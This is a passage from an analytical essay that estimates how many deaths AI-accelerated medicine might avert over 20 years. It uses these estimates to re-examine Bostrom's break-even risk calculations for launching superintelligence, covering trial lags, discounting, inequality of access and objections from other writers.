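The speedup matters most over 20 years, mainly because people disagree about it so much. A simpler version of the formula shows how the inputs work. When the cuts in death rates are small, the total over T years is close to

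c × D × r × (S − 1) × (T − L)² / 2

In the middle case this approximation gives 26 million, slightly more than the full formula. It overstates the total by much more when the speedup is large. Raising S from 2 to 10 multiplies S − 1 by nine. The total is proportional to coverage and to r. The lag enters as a squared term because a late start reduces both the number of years with extra progress and how much of it builds up in those years.

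Over shorter periods, the lag therefore matters most. With c = 0.6, a tenfold speedup would avert 69 million deaths in the first ten years if there were no lag, but 3 million if the lag were eight years. Someone who expects large benefits within Amodei's 5 to 10 years is relying mainly on fast trials, whatever research speedup they assume.

In the middle case, cutting the lag from eight years to five would raise the estimate from 23 million deaths averted to 36 million. Raising the speedup from three to five instead would bring it to 45 million. Raising coverage alone from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring it to 31 million, without any further discovery.

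### What the formula leaves out

The totals count postponed deaths, but the years of life gained depend on how much longer each person lives. In the earlier example of a cancer cure for people aged 60, each person saved gained about 11 years. At that rate, 23 million postponed deaths would add about 250 million years of life. If all 23 million were young children with 70 years ahead of them, the gain would be 1.6 billion years.

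Many of the people saved would also die of something else before the 20 years were over. The formula counts a death postponed from year 10 to year 18 as averted but does not add it back in year 18, so the actual number of deaths would fall by less than the totals. On the other hand, the formula keeps D at 61 million, while ageing populations will push it up. Changes in life expectancy avoid both problems because they depend on death rates at each age.

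The formula also assumes that r scales with S, so that ten times as much progress lowers death rates ten times as fast. Death rates may fall more slowly than that, because the causes of death that are easiest to treat may be tackled first. Faster research may also not lead to faster medical progress. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce far more without making proportionately more progress. OpenAI cites an estimate that research productivity in the United States has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. If that decline continued, some of the extra work by AI would be needed just to maintain the present pace of progress. The inputs already allow for this if S measures medical progress rather than research, but using Amodei's tenfold rise in discoveries as S assumes that medical progress will rise tenfold too.

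The formula would underestimate the effect of a drug that slowed ageing. In the earlier trial example, halving the speed of ageing cut the death rate by 35 percent after ten years. At r = 0.5 percent, a tenfold speedup lasting ten years brings 90 extra years of ordinary progress and lowers death rates by 36 percent. The drug alone would have about the same effect, and its benefit would keep growing.

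Amodei thinks such advances might lead to "escape velocity", where medicine improves fast enough for people now alive to keep ahead of ageing. Roughly, life expectancy would have to rise by at least a year every calendar year. With r = 0.5 percent, a tenfold speedup would add about 0.6 years per calendar year, and adding a full year would take a speedup of about 17. With r = 1.2 percent, a tenfold speedup would be enough. Escape velocity is therefore possible under the formula, but reaching it by ordinary progress requires the highest estimates of both r and the speedup. Anyone who expects it sooner would need a separate estimate of the chance and timing of a drug against ageing.

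The totals cover only new medicine. Existing treatments could perhaps prevent 4 to 9 million deaths a year if everyone received them. If AI helped health services prevent 2 million of those deaths a year, half the lower figure, it would avert 40 million over 20 years, more than the middle estimate for new drugs. Preventing them requires no new discovery, so the lag could be much shorter. Some of them might be prevented without AI as countries grow richer.

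### A range and a way to state it

The table combines the inputs into four cases, all with r = 0.5 percent and c = 0.6. The last column gives the added life expectancy where new treatments spread as widely as past drugs did among Americans.

| Case | Deaths averted in 20 years | Added life expectancy by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold speedup after 10 years | 8 million | 0.6 years |
| Threefold after 8 years | 23 million | 1.4 years |
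| Fivefold after 5 years | 69 million | 3.5 years |
| Tenfold after 2 years | 194 million | 9.3 years |

The first case keeps today's trials and assumes that medicine as a whole speeds up as much as current AI might speed up a research project. The last case is close to what Amodei describes, with drugs going from idea to patient in about two years.

A reasonable estimate is that new medicine would avert between 8 million and 190 million deaths in the 20 years after powerful AI arrives, most likely tens of millions. Uncertainty about r widens the range. In the middle case, new medicine would avert 10 million deaths at the lowest value of r and 48 million at the highest. An estimate should therefore state the speedup, the lag, the period and the coverage along with the number of deaths. For the middle case, that would be "about 23 million deaths postponed in 20 years, if medicine progresses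 three times as fast from the eighth year and reaches the rest of the world half as well as it reaches rich countries". Readers who expect faster trials or a larger speedup can then change those inputs and recalculate the total.

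## How the figures change the case for accepting risk

Arguments for building advanced AI quickly often begin with a daily death toll. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts it at 170,000 people, and other arguments use 150,000. The 61 million deaths in 2023 come to about 167,000 a day, so the higher figure is closer to the present toll. If AI would save all these people, each day of delay would mean that many more deaths.

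That conclusion assumes that deaths stop when AI arrives, but the reductions estimated in the previous section are much smaller. In the middle case, a one-year delay in AI's arrival would lead to about 3.7 million more deaths over the 20 years, or about 10,000 per day of delay. In the most optimistic case, it would lead to about 19 million more, or 52,000 per day.

If medicine ended nearly all deaths ten years after AI arrived, delaying AI by a day would still mean an extra day's deaths, ten years later. A lag alone therefore does not defeat the argument for accepting risk. But the number of people who die each day overstates the lives lost to a day's delay, because medicine may never end most deaths.

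### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it.

Without it, he gives people now alive an average of 40 more years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone with that constant risk would live about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

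(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below the break-even risk of 97 percent. That threshold counts only people now alive, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he picked the 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that the model does not show that a 97 percent risk is "acceptable". The model ignores differences between people and treats the thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first. But the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers could easily take them that way. Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If pressed for a practical lesson, he would have developers move quickly until they have the technology, then perhaps pause briefly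 before deploying it fully.

### Smaller gains from medicine

If a successful launch adds G years to the 40 that people already expect, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × (40 + G) > 40. The break-even risk is therefore

G / (40 + G)

The next table pairs several values of G with medical advances of about that size, using the earlier estimates for single cures and slower ageing.

| Years gained | Break-even risk | An advance of about that size |
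|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | Curing all cancer |
| 5 | 11% | Slowing ageing by a fifth |
| 20 | 33% | Slowing ageing by slightly more than half |
| 75 | 65% | Doubling the human lifespan to 150 |
| 1,360 | 97% | Keeping everyone's risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's |

Bostrom includes the 20-year case as an example of what might happen if medicine did not change the underlying processes of ageing. Even Amodei's boldest prediction, a doubled lifespan, gives a threshold well below 97 percent.

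A compressed century of ordinary medical progress gives a much lower break-even risk. It would add six years of life at the central estimate, which gives a break-even risk of 13 percent, and 14 years at the highest estimate, which gives 26 percent. Both percentages are slightly too high, because people now alive would see some of that progress without AI.

Medicine can also make life better without making it longer. Bostrom accounts for this by weighting each year by its quality. If treatments made every remaining year 10 percent better but added none, the break-even risk would be 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 percent, the same as for four extra years. Drugs for pain, depression or arthritis could therefore matter as much to this calculation as a cure for a major cause of death.

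### A long wait for the first patients

In Bostrom's models, the death rate falls to its new level at the moment of a successful launch. His later sections add safety research, pauses and tests, but none adds a delay between the launch and the first treatments. Yet he writes that AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to bring large falls in mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass extensive clinical trials and then take time to spread around the world. He doesn't explain why the same obstacles would not apply after the launch.

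Adding the lag is straightforward. Suppose people keep dying at 1 in 40 a year for L years, and those still alive then gain G years on average. The average remaining life after a successful launch is

40 + G × exp(−L/40)

where exp(−L/40) is the share of people who survive the lag. For a lag of ten years it is 78 percent, and for 30 years it is 47 percent.

| Lag | Break-even risk if life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | If survivors gain 20 years | If survivors gain 5 years | If survivors gain 2 years |
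|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 96% | 28% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| 30 years | 94% | 19% | 5.6% | 2.3% |

A ten-year lag barely changes the 97 percent break-even risk, although 22 percent of people die before any treatment arrives. The others gain so much that the average over everyone is still about 1,100 years, more than 27 times the 40 years at risk. A 30-year lag doubles the chance of success needed to justify a launch, but only from about 3 percent to 6 percent. If the final gain is 2 years instead of 1,360, the break-even risk falls below 5 percent even with no lag.

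Trials and factories therefore matter most to how many deaths medicine postpones in the next decade or two, but whether the medical gains could outweigh a very large risk depends mainly on the biology of ageing.

The constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year overstates early deaths. Because many people are young, about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, so only 7 or 8 percent of those now alive would die during a ten-year lag. Correcting for this leaves the break-even risk for the 1,400-year case at 97 percent.

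Bostrom expects old people to favour an early launch, since they have few years to lose and are least able to wait. But in the earlier example of 60-year-olds, 70 percent of those who reached 80 died before 90. If an 80-year-old has about eight years left and a new treatment would add two, the break-even risk is about 20 percent with no lag and 7 percent with a ten-year lag. When the gain is modest, slow trials remove most of the benefit the oldest people would get from a fast launch.

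The small effect of a lag on the 97 percent also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers people who discount the future, valuing each year 3 percent less than the one before. For them, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. The break-even risk falls to 44 percent. A ten-year lag then lowers it to 31 percent, and a 30-year lag to 13 percent. For these people, the speed of trials matters a great deal even if medicine eventually stops ageing.

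### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom does allow for mortality to fall without superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now. He also models a sudden fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 just as superintelligence becomes available. In that case, if it were available today with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3.

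He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be an increase, because AI that is nearly as capable could help people make bioweapons or set off a war. Doubling the death rate only modestly shortens the best pause.

One reader objected that the paper models eight schedules of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress on longevity has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

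The probability that ordinary research would eventually stop ageing affects how much people would lose if superintelligence were never launched. If it would do so as completely as superintelligence could, people now alive can already expect to live, on average, far more than another 40 years.

| When research stops ageing without superintelligence | Average years people now alive can expect | Break-even risk of launching today |
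|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 97% |
| In 50 years | 430 | 69% |
| In 30 years | 682 | 51% |

These figures assume that a successful launch would stop ageing at once. Even a one-in-four chance of success in 30 years, with no success otherwise, would raise the average to about 200 years and lower the break-even risk to 86 percent. If less capable AI could do much of the medical research, some of the benefit would be available without taking the larger risk.

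### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model the risk of catastrophe falls each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The wait that gives people now alive the most years on average is

wait = ln[p × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)] / k

Here p is the risk of launching today, k is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the current death rate of 1 in 40, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best to launch immediately. The table assumes that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

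| Result of a successful launch | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same after a 10-year lag | 9 months | 9.4 years |
| The same after a 30-year lag | 12 months | 9.7 years |
| 20 extra years | 11 years | 20 years |
| 5 extra years | 21 years | 30 years |
| 2 extra years | 29 years | 38 years |

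The first row matches the paper, and the others apply the same formula to different medical assumptions. When the gain is 1,360 years, a long wait does great harm because each person who dies during it loses so many years. When the gain is five years, the people who die waiting lose little compared with the 40 years everyone would lose in a catastrophe.

Waits of decades are less plausible than the formula suggests, because safety research may not keep up a steady pace. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that progress is very fast in the first months after the technology exists, then gradually slows to 2 percent a year. The best pause is then usually between a few months and a few years. That model still assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, and makes life twice as good, so it doesn't show what people should do if the medical gains are small.

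The best wait also changes if people care even a little about future generations. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the 20 percent case for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make human survival more likely. The best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. By the paper's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

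### Mortality in Charles Jones's model

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published another model of this trade-off, in which a society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers mortality, the tolerable risk is much higher.

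Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate. His model uses the same death rate at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy. Bostrom's formula then gives a break-even risk of 50 percent.

But for real people, whose risk of dying rises with age, halving the death rate adds only about eight years of life, which gives a break-even risk of 17 percent. The same halving therefore supports three times as much risk in a model without ageing as in one with it. Anyone who uses a constant death rate should state the gain in years and check whether the medicine they are considering could produce that gain.

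### Who would get the extra years

Other readers questioned whether everyone would receive the treatments. One pointed out that if only about 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than a thousandth of a year, and almost no risk would be worth taking.

Less extreme inequality lowers the break-even risk much less. If 60 percent of people received the full benefit and the rest received nothing, the average would be 856 years and the break-even risk would be 95 percent. The break-even risk would be 77 percent if 10 percent of people received the full benefit, and 25 percent if 1 percent did.

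These averages hide a conflict between people who would be treated and people who wouldn't. The untreated gain no years, so any added risk of extinction is a loss for them. Bostrom's model counts a launch as worthwhile if those treated gain enough, even if most people only bear the risk. Poor countries have often waited many years for new medicines, so people there could reasonably ask for firm delivery plans before accepting any extra risk.

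In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if developers can build a superintelligence that does what people want. But he objects to how Bostrom uses that premise, because many people also care about future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

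A much longer life may be worth less to people than the 1,400 years suggest. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. On that view, people would gain only the years they now lose by dying before 70, and the break-even risk would be far below 97 percent.

Bostrom replies that people often undervalue long lives because they picture extra years of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living even when ill, but it doesn't show how large a risk of dying now they would accept for centuries of extra life.
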